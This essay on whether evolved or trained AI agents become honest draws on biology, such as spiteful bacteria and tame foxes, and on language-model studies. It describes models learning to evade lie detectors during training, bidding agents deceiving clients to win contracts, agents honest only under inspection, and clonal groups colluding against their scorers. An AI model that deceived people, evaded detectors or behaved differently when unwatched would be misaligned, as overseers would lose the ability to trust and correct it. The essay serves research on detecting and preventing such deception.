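Agents that can see signs of kinship can direct harm at strangers. A "greenbeard" is a gene that gives its carriers a visible trait and makes them treat others according to whether they have it. In Gardner's example, red fire ant workers carrying one such gene kill queens that lack it. If a share p of the competitors carry a tag, a carrier's relatedness to those without it, measured at the tag gene, is −p/(1 − p). When 1% carry the tag, relatedness is about −0.01, so attacking the others is hardly ever worthwhile. But if an arena of ten happens to contain three carriers, they make up 30% of the local competition, and relatedness is −0.43.

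Partner choice poses a difficulty because it depends on agents recognising one another, which could also let them identify kin. A designer could let agents see each other's past conduct but not their genomes, but clones behave alike, so agents might still learn to identify kin from the record.

Whole groups can also be rivals. If ten clonal groups share one arena and the search ranks them against one another, a group gains by destroying b units of a rival's food if it loses less than b/9 units of its own. Keeping each group in its own arena prevents this, but then selection can't favour honesty towards outsiders, because groups never meet outsiders.

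### Bacteria that poison strangers

Inglis, Roberts and colleagues tested the theory on bacteria in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (2011). One strain of *P. aeruginosa* produces a toxin that kills a second strain but not the producer's own clones, which are immune. Making the toxin reduces the producer's growth, and cells may have to burst to release it. Toxin production therefore harms both the producer and its victims, who are all non-kin.

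The researchers first checked that the toxin explained the difference between the strains. When grown separately, the sensitive strain outgrew the producer but had no significant advantage over a mutant of the producer that couldn't make the toxin. When the producer and the sensitive strain shared a tube, the producer had a large advantage unless it started out very rare.

The main experiment independently varied relatedness and the scale of competition. To vary relatedness, the researchers started each tube with a single strain in half of the populations and with an equal mixture of the two strains in the rest. For global competition, they pooled the tubes after ten hours of growth and picked colonies at random to start the next round, so more productive tubes contributed more. For local competition, they sampled the tubes separately, which removed the advantage of being in a productive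 tube. All populations began with equal numbers of the two strains and went through five transfers, with six replicates of each combination.

| Tubes started with | Competition | What happened to the poison producers |
|---|---|---|
| One strain | Global | Died out in every population |
| One strain | Local | No significant change from 50% |
| Both strains | Global | Increased |
| Both strains | Local | Increased |

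Producers did better with mixed tubes and with local competition. Mixing had a much stronger effect (F = 43.16) than the scale of competition (F = 6.08), where F measures the size of an effect relative to random variation.

The scale of competition tended to matter more in the tubes with one strain, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. The producers in those tubes had no other strain to poison, and local competition only protected them from the faster-growing strain. Part of the apparent benefit of local competition to spite may therefore have been a lack of selection against slow growth.

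Inglis and colleagues expected a weak effect in the mixed tubes because producers started at 50%. Their model assumes that two cells start each group. Suppose that making the toxin slows a producer's growth by 1% and exposure slows a sensitive neighbour's by 10%. If producers make up 1% of the whole population, their relative fitness is about 4.5% above average under local competition but 0.9% below average under global competition. If they make up half, their advantage is a little over 2% under local competition and 2% under global competition. The two are close because many of the distant bacteria that benefit from a victim's death are producers too.

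An earlier experiment by Griffin and colleagues used almost the same design to study bacteria that release a shared, iron-gathering substance. Those cooperators did best with high relatedness and global competition, the conditions under which the poisoners died out. This is encouraging for a designer, since clonal groups that compete across the whole population should both favour help and disfavour spite. However, such groups could still deceive outsiders whenever they gain by it.

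### Altruism that evolves with war

*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) describes how generosity inside a group and hostility towards outsiders could evolve together. In the bacterial experiments, by contrast, spite and cooperation did best under opposite conditions.

They simulated 20 groups of 26 early humans, each of whom inherited two traits. Altruists gave up 0.01 units to produce 0.02 units for the group to share. Parochial agents were hostile to other groups and missed out on the benefits of peaceful contact with them. Only agents with both traits, the parochial altruists, fought in wars. *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007) specifies the steps of each generation:

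1. The program pairs the groups. If 90% of each group are tolerant, the chance of a hostile meeting is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If only 30% are tolerant, it is 91%.
2. A hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters. If fighters make up 80% of one group and 50% of the other, the probability is 30%. The stronger group then wins 65% of the time, and the rest of the wars end in a draw.
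3. Each fighter on either side dies with a probability of 14%. If the stronger group wins, each survivor on the losing side dies with a probability of 2.5 times the difference in fighters, in this case 75%. Offspring of the winners replace the dead.
4. Members of each group reproduce according to their payoffs, with some mutation, and a quarter of each group migrates.

All the agents started out tolerant and selfish. Over 50,000 generations, the populations spent most of their time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of agents were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, about two thirds were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings were hostile. Populations could switch between the two states in fewer than 200 generations.

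Neither altruism nor parochialism could spread alone. A parochial altruist would usually have had more offspring if it became tolerant or selfish, even after allowing for the greater risk that its group would lose a war. The combination spread because groups with many fighters took over the territory of groups with few. Evenly matched groups rarely fought, so victories mostly benefited groups that already had many parochial altruists.

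The simulation didn't require extreme violence. In its warlike state, war killed 3.6% of the population each generation, less than a third of one estimate for early humans. Larger groups and more migration made the groups more alike, which reduced both the number of wars and the share of parochial altruists.

A search that replaces its worst groups with copies of its best resembles conquest. If groups can improve their rank by attacking or deceiving one another, selection might favour agents that are loyal to insiders and hostile to outsiders. Altruism could also spread if generous groups had more offspring than selfish ones in peacetime, but Choi and Bowles deliberately excluded this from their model. A designer can include it by copying groups that find more food, which rewards cooperation without any need for an enemy.

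According to Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, most scholars now consider the model's genetic interpretation implausible as an account of human evolution because it relies on extra assumptions. A version in which people acquire the two traits through culture remains possible. This criticism matters less for software, where a designer may create the assumed conditions by choice or by accident.

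Böhm and colleagues also measured altruism and parochialism separately in 1,121 people. For altruism, participants divided money between themselves and a member of their own group. For parochialism, they divided money between an insider and an outsider, with nothing at stake for themselves. Among German students, German football fans and American party supporters, more altruistic people tended to favour insiders less, with correlations of roughly 0.5 between altruism and even-handedness.

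The study also included 111 Nyangatom, members of an Ethiopian society in violent conflict with its neighbours. Among them, the two preferences were uncorrelated. People who lived near the hostile border were more altruistic towards other Nyangatom than people in the interior were, but no more parochial. However, nearly everyone in both areas favoured insiders, so there was little variation in parochialism to detect.

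In humans, kindness to insiders doesn't always bring hostility to outsiders, and can even go with less of it. But someone who treats insiders and outsiders alike has a preference that covers both, and a search that tests agents only inside their groups can't select for that preference over one that covers only insiders.

### Are humans outsiders?

Language models provide some evidence about how artificial agents treat humans as a group. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 language-model agents into two arbitrary groups. Each agent repeatedly chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others, where more for one meant less for the other. When one recipient came from each group, the agents favoured the one from their own group. This bias vanished when the researchers told the agents that the other group was entirely human, but it could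 return when the agents weren't sure of this.

The researchers suggest that the models absorbed group bias from human writing and separately learned a norm of treating humans well. Agents that evolve from scratch in an arena would have no such norm unless the search favoured it. The experiment measured how agents divided points, not whether they told the truth.

A discussion under *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, addresses honesty more directly. The post suggests that people may have become deceptive, manipulative and hungry for power largely through competition with one another. AI systems that train together might acquire the same traits, and further training on real tasks might not remove them.

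One commenter pointed out that honesty arose through the same process, so they were unsure whether a system that learned from human approval would be more or less deceptive than one that evolved among other agents. They leaned towards optimism.

Another commenter disagreed, arguing that honesty evolved because groups benefited when their members could make commitments or penalize lying. A single AI system that adapts to people who hardly change in response faces no such pressure, so the commenter thought deception would almost certainly do better than honesty. They saw slightly more hope for honesty among AI systems that evolve together, but still expected deception to win by default because there is no selection between groups.

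The first commenter replied that training many agents together might create selection between groups, or whatever other pressure made humans honest. The second answered with an argument from the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. A gene for rescuing drowning children can spread if rescuers take a 10% risk of dying to save their own child, who has a 50% chance of carrying the gene, because such rescues save five copies of the gene for each one lost. The advantage shrinks for more distant relatives and eventually disappears.

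The first commenter then asked whether designers should give AI selection this property, or whether AI systems would still be honest only with each other. Nobody in the thread answered.

Hamilton's rule suggests that selection alone should favour any lie to humans that raises the agents' score, but not spite towards humans. Humans don't carry the agents' genes, so their losses don't reduce the number of copies a genome leaves. They also don't compete with the agents for places in the next generation, so the agents gain nothing merely by harming them.

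Clonal groups might even be better than rivals at deceiving the people who score them. If the search let agents report lies, a rival could gain by exposing a competitor, but a clone that exposed another clone would lower the score of the genome they share. Another comment under *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* makes the related point that someone may be confident that one AI system isn't working against them without being confident about a thousand copies working together.

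The optimist's case is strongest if people change how they respond to deception. The second commenter's argument, like Harris's model, assumes an audience that hardly changes. But people who learn from being deceived can abandon dishonest agents, change the score or inspect the agents' drives, and these same pressures can favour honesty between agents. Honesty might also extend to humans by luck, if the search found a general aversion to sending false signals rather than one limited to lights shown to groupmates.

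A designer can select for honesty toward outsiders, rather than leaving it to luck, by including outsiders in the score. Suppose the program lets groups meet strangers and adds to each group's score a fraction v of what the strangers gain or lose through that group's actions. A false light that gains the group 1 unit and makes a stranger lose 4 then changes the score by 1 − 4v, so it raises the score only if v is below one quarter. The stranger could be a member of another group or a simulated person. The program must measure the stranger's loss, which is easy when the loss is food in a simulated arena but much harder when the victim is a real person who never discovers the lie.

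## Whether honesty lasts when nobody is checking

The changes to the search described so far all act on agents while a program is scoring them. A designer usually wants to use the agents afterwards, where nobody inspects their signals or adds up what their victims lose. An agent with an honest drive would keep signalling truthfully there, but an agent whose honesty depended on the inspections might start to lie. During inspections, the two agents behave the same way and get the same score, so selection can't favour either one.

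### Telling an honest drive from conditional honesty

Suppose a red lamp lights up above the board whenever the program inspects the foragers' signals. One genome makes all deception unpleasant to its carriers, and another makes it unpleasant only when the lamp is on. If the lamp is on throughout every trial, both genomes produce honest agents, and which one spreads is a matter of chance. If it is on in only half of the trials, the second genome spreads, because its carriers get more food by lying in the other half.

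Unannounced inspections remove the advantage of lying only when unchecked, since the agents can't tell when it is safe to lie. But a drive to be honest may still depend on another condition that changes after the search ends, just as Ofria's digital organisms responded to the inputs he repeated in every test.

A designer can find out which kind of agent a search has produced by stopping the search and changing the conditions. Three changes are useful: removing the penalty and every sign of inspection, giving the agents different partners, and applying a detector that was not used in selection. The table shows how four agents, all of which appeared honest during the search, would respond to each change on its own.

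| Why the agent looked honest during the search | Red lamp off | Partners that cannot leave | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| It finds all deception unpleasant | Stays honest | Stays honest | Finds no deception |
| It finds deception unpleasant only under the red lamp | Starts to lie | Stays honest | Finds no deception |
| It wants only food, but partners leave liars | Stays honest | Starts to lie | Finds no deception |
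| It misleads its neighbours in a way that the inspections miss | No change | No change | Finds deception |

Each of the last three agents fails only one test, so a designer needs all three.

A test is informative only if lying would gain the agent food, because an agent with nothing to gain may tell the truth whatever its drive. An agent that has learned to be honest may also continue out of habit for thousands of moves before it discovers that lying now brings more food. A designer can avoid this problem by raising newborn agents from the same genomes in the new conditions, since newborns inherit drives but not habits. If they have had time to learn to lie, and lying would bring them more food, but they still signal honestly, their honesty probably comes from the drive.

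The program must also stop copying agents during the test. If evolution continues without checks, even a fully honest drive can disappear from the population, although it may last for each honest agent's whole life. Suppose that honest agents have a fitness of 10 and unpenalised liars have a fitness of 11. The ratio of liars to honest agents then grows by 10% per generation. If lying stays as advantageous as it was at first, liars that start as 1% of the population make up half of it after about 48 generations.

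For the third test, suppose that the old and new detectors each catch 80% of ordinary lies and wrongly flag 5% of true signals. After the search, the old detector flags 5% of signals, which suggests that the agents have stopped lying. If the new detector flags 62%, the share of lies, L, must satisfy

0.8L + 0.05(1 − L) = 0.62

so about 76% of the signals are false, and the agents have evolved to evade the old detector. The two detectors must make different mistakes for this to work. The new one also loses its value if the designer repeatedly discards populations that fail it and runs the search again, because it then becomes part of the selection.

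Passing these tests gives limited assurance. If an agent tells no lies in 300 independent trials, a designer can be 95% confident that it lies less than about 1% of the time. That estimate applies only to conditions like those in the trials.

### Language models trained with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied whether using a lie detector in a language model's training makes the model honest. They built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each containing background facts, a question about them, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. One answer admits the incident and the other denies it.

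The detector was a simple classifier that read the activity in the middle of the model's network. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples and then used it to help score the rest. An undetected lie received 2 points, a true answer 1 point and a detected lie −1. These points represent a cheap reviewer who prefers convincing lies to the truth, backed by an expert who checks any answer that the detector flags. A formula turned the points into a preference between the two answers:

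probability of preferring the lie = e^(points for lie) / (e^(points for lie) + e^(points for truth))

The result is 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. (The paper prints 5% for the second figure, which doesn't fit its own scores.)

An undetected lie scores 1 point more than a true answer, and a detected lie scores 2 points less. The threshold for penalties, g/(g + P), is then 1/3, so lying should score worse on average than telling the truth once the detector catches more than a third of lies.

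Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cundy and Gleave first trained this model to imitate the preferred answers, then trained the resulting reference model further with one of two methods. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from the dataset's fixed pairs of answers. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes eight answers to each question. A second model, trained to predict the reviewers' preferences, scores these answers, and the training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Both methods use KL regularisation, with an adjustable strength, to limit how far the model drifts from the reference model.

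GPT-4o, which played no part in the scoring, then compared the trained models' answers with the background facts. The table shows results for three of the models on the same 100 questions.

| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught in the dataset | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

GRPO produced mostly deceptive models at detection rates far above one third. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the models lied in response to the vast majority of questions, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of these lies. A model that tries out its own answers can shift towards lies that escape detection, so the detection rate falls during training. The one-third threshold would be correct if every lie were equally likely to be caught.

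With DPO, the model lied in fewer than a quarter of its answers at realistic detection rates. It never tried out its own answers during training, so it had less chance to learn which lies would succeed.

The limit on drift mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a detection rate of about 70%, GRPO models with a weak limit told undetected lies in about 90% of their answers, but deception fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave strengthened the limit. At a detection rate of about 90%, the limit made much less difference. When they replaced the scoring model with one that had learned from the exact points, deception generally increased. With this model, the share of answers containing lies rose from about 25% to about 90% when the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%.

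Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend using a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, choosing a training method that explores little, and keeping the model close to an honest reference model. They also advise checking the result with a monitor that had no influence on training, which is the third test described above.

That test shows that some of the models had become more honest instead of learning to evade the detector. It doesn't show that they had acquired a drive for honesty, because the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions. A model might answer questions from that dataset truthfully and still lie in a different kind of conversation.

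### Larger models and unfamiliar data

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, including Cundy and Gleave, extended the experiment to models with up to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Larger models might be better at exploiting the detector's weaknesses, but their internal activity might also be easier for a detector to read.

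The researchers kept drift from the reference model roughly constant across model sizes. With a detector that caught 99% of lies in the dataset, undetected lies made up 34% of the answers from a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% of those from the largest. Even the largest model was still far from reliably honest, and the decline with size was robust only when the detector caught at least 80% of lies.

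The improvement came from the larger reference models, which lied less to begin with. This more than made up for the larger scoring models, which tended to be better at learning the cheap reviewer's preference for undetected lies. In twelve of fourteen sets of experiments, the reference model's honesty and the scoring model's preferences affected the outcome about equally. How honest a model becomes therefore depends on how honest it was before training as well as on what the training rewards.

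Detectors worked less well on unfamiliar data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on another dataset and set them to catch 90% of the lies in DolusChat. Those that read the activity of Qwen models wrongly flagged more than 30% of the truthful answers. A detector trained on other models' answers also performed poorly on answers written by the model it was monitoring. At the most sensitive settings, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers from an 8-billion-parameter model.

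In a version of the method without expert review, every flagged answer received −1 point, whether or not it was true. This resembles an evolutionary search that subtracts fitness automatically. The results were similar to those of the standard method: 10–20% of answers were undetected lies when the detector caught at least 90% of lies in the dataset.

In both papers, the detector affected only the labels on the training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite work by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) in which models learned to evade a detector that fed directly into their reward. A large enough penalty or a strict enough limit on drift prevented this. An evolutionary search that subtracts fitness for detected lies is closer to the setup in Taufeeque and colleagues' work.

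These experiments tested only one kind of detector. In the UK AI Security Institute report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found more generally that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Bidding agents that rewrite their own instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that competed with no penalty for lying. In each of its 50 scenarios, two language-model agents bid for a contract. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and delivery times. A client agent saw only the bidders' public statements and chose the winner. An auditor agent later compared the statements with the profiles, but its findings did not affect who won.

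Each bidder then reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. Ying and colleagues call this single step of self-revision "evolution", although there was no population and no program copied the winners or discarded the losers. The table shows the results for six models that had no instructions about whether to deceive.

| Model | Bids won before and after revision | Sessions with at least one falsehood | False claims per session |
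|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 3.62 → 3.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 3.02 → 3.42 |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 3.54 → 3.78 |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 3.46 → 3.92 |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 3.26 → 3.64 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 3.06 → 3.54 |

Ying and colleagues conclude that agents learn to win by deceiving, but nearly all the sessions contained falsehoods both before and after the revision. The average win rate rose from 6% to 37%, while the number of false claims rose by only about a tenth. The agents may have learned to tell more convincing lies, but they may also have become better at presenting their real strengths. When Qwen had explicit permission to deceive, its win rate rose from 12% to 56% even though it made slightly fewer false claims than before.

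Comparing agents with and without this permission is a simple test of conditional honesty. Before the revision, agents deceived in 67% of turns when they had permission and 48% when they had no instructions on the matter, so some of their restraint depended on not having permission. After the revision, the figures were 76% and 63%. On these averages, the gap narrowed from 19 percentage points to 13, though Ying and colleagues say it vanished.

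Ying and colleagues also let agents revise their instructions with a given aim, such as deception or honesty, and then tested the resulting strategies in nine new scenarios. Agents that made no revisions won 11–22% of these contests. Agents that aimed to deceive did much better, and the Gemini and Qwen versions won every time. The Qwen version that aimed for honesty won 67%. They infer that deception is a general skill, while honesty has to fit the situation.

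This comparison is weaker than it looks because the gap between 67% and 100% is only three scenarios out of nine. The "honesty-guided" agents also weren't particularly honest. In the original contests, the Gemini and Kimi versions made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that revised their instructions without aiming for honesty. The honesty-guided agents used deception in a smaller share of their turns, about 40%, but the experiment still can't show how well a truthful strategy would transfer.

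In their own reports, agents recognised all of the deception that the auditor found in their statements when they had aimed for honesty or had no particular aim. After they had aimed to deceive, Gemini recognised only 67% of it and Qwen 70%. A designer who relied on agents to report their own lies could therefore miss some of them just when deception became more common.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once a population has adopted it, rare alternatives cannot displace it. They didn't test this, since no alternative strategy had the chance to spread. They also acknowledge that the arena may not capture the effects of long-term reputation. An agent that lost future clients after breaking a promise might have revised its instructions differently.

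### What breeding for tameness changed in foxes

Animal breeding provides evidence that selecting for outward behaviour can also change what produces it. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness, starting with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. The breeders put a hand into each fox's cage and watched how it reacted. According to *Human Social Evolution*, they bred from about the tamest 10% in each generation. Within a few generations, foxes were seeking contact with people instead of fearing or attacking them. Researchers also bred a second line for aggression and kept a third without selecting for behaviour.

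A frightened fox might have passed the breeders' test by staying still, at least in the early generations. Measuring stress hormones can reveal such hidden fear, and these measurements played no part in selection because the breeders selected only on behaviour.

Gulevich, Shikhevich and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of selection for behavior on the blood glucose level in foxes*, shut eight females from each of the tame, aggressive and unselected lines in a carrier for ten minutes. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose significantly in the unselected and aggressive foxes but didn't change in the tame ones. The tame foxes also had the lowest levels before the test and two hours after it.

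Holding the foxes gave a less complete result. Alexandrovich, Antonov and colleagues (2023), in *The expression profile of genes associated with behavior, stress, and adult neurogenesis*, held 11 males from each line for 15 minutes. This was new to the animals because nobody had picked up foxes during selection. Cortisol rose in all three lines, but least in the tame foxes and most in the aggressive ones. Resting levels didn't differ significantly between tame and unselected males.

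The tame foxes' calm therefore extended beyond the breeders' test, although it was incomplete. Part of the difference also seems heritable. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* reports that the tame line had lower cortisol than ordinary Finnish farm foxes, both before and after people caught and restrained the animals. Hybrids of the two had intermediate levels.

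However, tame behaviour and low stress hormones don't always go together. Alexandrovich and colleagues mention a similar experiment on rats in which, after more than sixty generations, the tame and aggressive lines no longer differed in their hormonal response to stress. They suggest that the aggressive rats may have adapted.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, criticise the usual account of the experiment. Belyaev's foxes were descended from animals on Canadian fur farms, not taken from the wild. People had bred foxes on those farms since the late nineteenth century, and some of the animals were already unusually friendly. The breeders could draw on this existing genetic variation, which helps to explain the rapid change. The fox populations were also small enough for chance alone to produce large genetic differences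 between them.

The founders' history is disputed. Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story* reports that Lyudmila Trut, who took part in the experiment from the start and later ran it, rejects the argument, though she accepts that less than 10% of fur-farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive. Even a few such animals could have been enough for breeders who kept only the tamest tenth of each generation.

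Much of the criticism concerns the "domestication syndrome", the idea that selection for tameness alone also produces floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats. Lord and colleagues found that most of these traits predated the experiment. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* supports them on skull shape, because it found a larger difference between farmed and wild foxes than between the tame and unselected lines. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* replies that Lord and colleagues' criteria were too restrictive. But doubts about ears and coats don't undermine the hormone results, and Lord and colleagues accept that the selected foxes have heritable differences in social development.

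The argument about chance does apply to hormones. If the three lines had diverged only by chance, the order (tame, unselected, aggressive) that Alexandrovich and colleagues found after holding the foxes would still appear one time in six. Several separate tame lines would be much stronger evidence. In software, a designer can easily produce separate lines by running the same search many times.

Unlike a liar, a fox on a farm also gained little or nothing from staying afraid, so losing its fear was an easy way to become tame. A liar that hides its lies keeps the food they bring. The fox experiment shows that selection on behaviour can change the underlying drive, but it gives less reason to expect this when an animal or agent gains more by hiding the drive than by losing it.

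### From trained models to evolved drives

In the experiments with lie detectors, GRPO favoured answers that escaped the detector, so a detection rate measured before selection can overstate how many lies will be caught afterwards. This should also apply to evolutionary search, where penalties can favour lies that are harder to catch. A designer should therefore keep measuring the rate as the population evolves.

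The exact detection rates in the language-model experiments don't carry over to evolved agents. GRPO gives a model a separate score for each answer, whereas an evolutionary search often gives an agent only one score for its whole life. That single score provides much less information about which lies went undetected, so evasion may take longer to evolve. However, an ordinary evolutionary search doesn't limit how far agents drift from their ancestors. A low mutation rate slows this drift, but small changes add up over many generations. A designer could instead reduce the fitness of agents whose behaviour differs too much from that of an honest reference agent, if one exists.

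The Llama models also had a head start, because their developers had already trained them to be honest. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lied in only about 22% of its answers before the experiment. Belyaev's foxes likewise came from stock that included some friendly animals. A search that starts with random genomes has no such advantage, so these results may overstate how easily it would find an honest drive.

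Another difference is that GRPO and DPO adjust a model's behaviour directly, whereas the outer loop changes only the drive. A designer therefore can't tell from a trained model's honest answer how an agent with an evolved drive would learn to behave in a new world. To find out, the designer would have to raise newborn agents without inspections, as described above.

The bidding experiment is closer to the inner loop, because each agent improved its own strategy. It offers no evidence about which drives an evolutionary search would select. But it suggests that capable agents may deceive even without an inherited drive to do so, because these models made false claims in most sessions when their only goal was to win the contract.

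In one respect, simple evolved agents are easier to check than language models. The program that runs the foragers' board has a record of what is in every box, so it can compare each light with the truth instead of inferring a lie from activity inside a network. It can also do this without giving the agents any sign that they are being checked. This advantage shrinks as the agents' world becomes more complicated, because the program must then assess promises, omissions and misleading hints, which may require a detector that makes mistakes.
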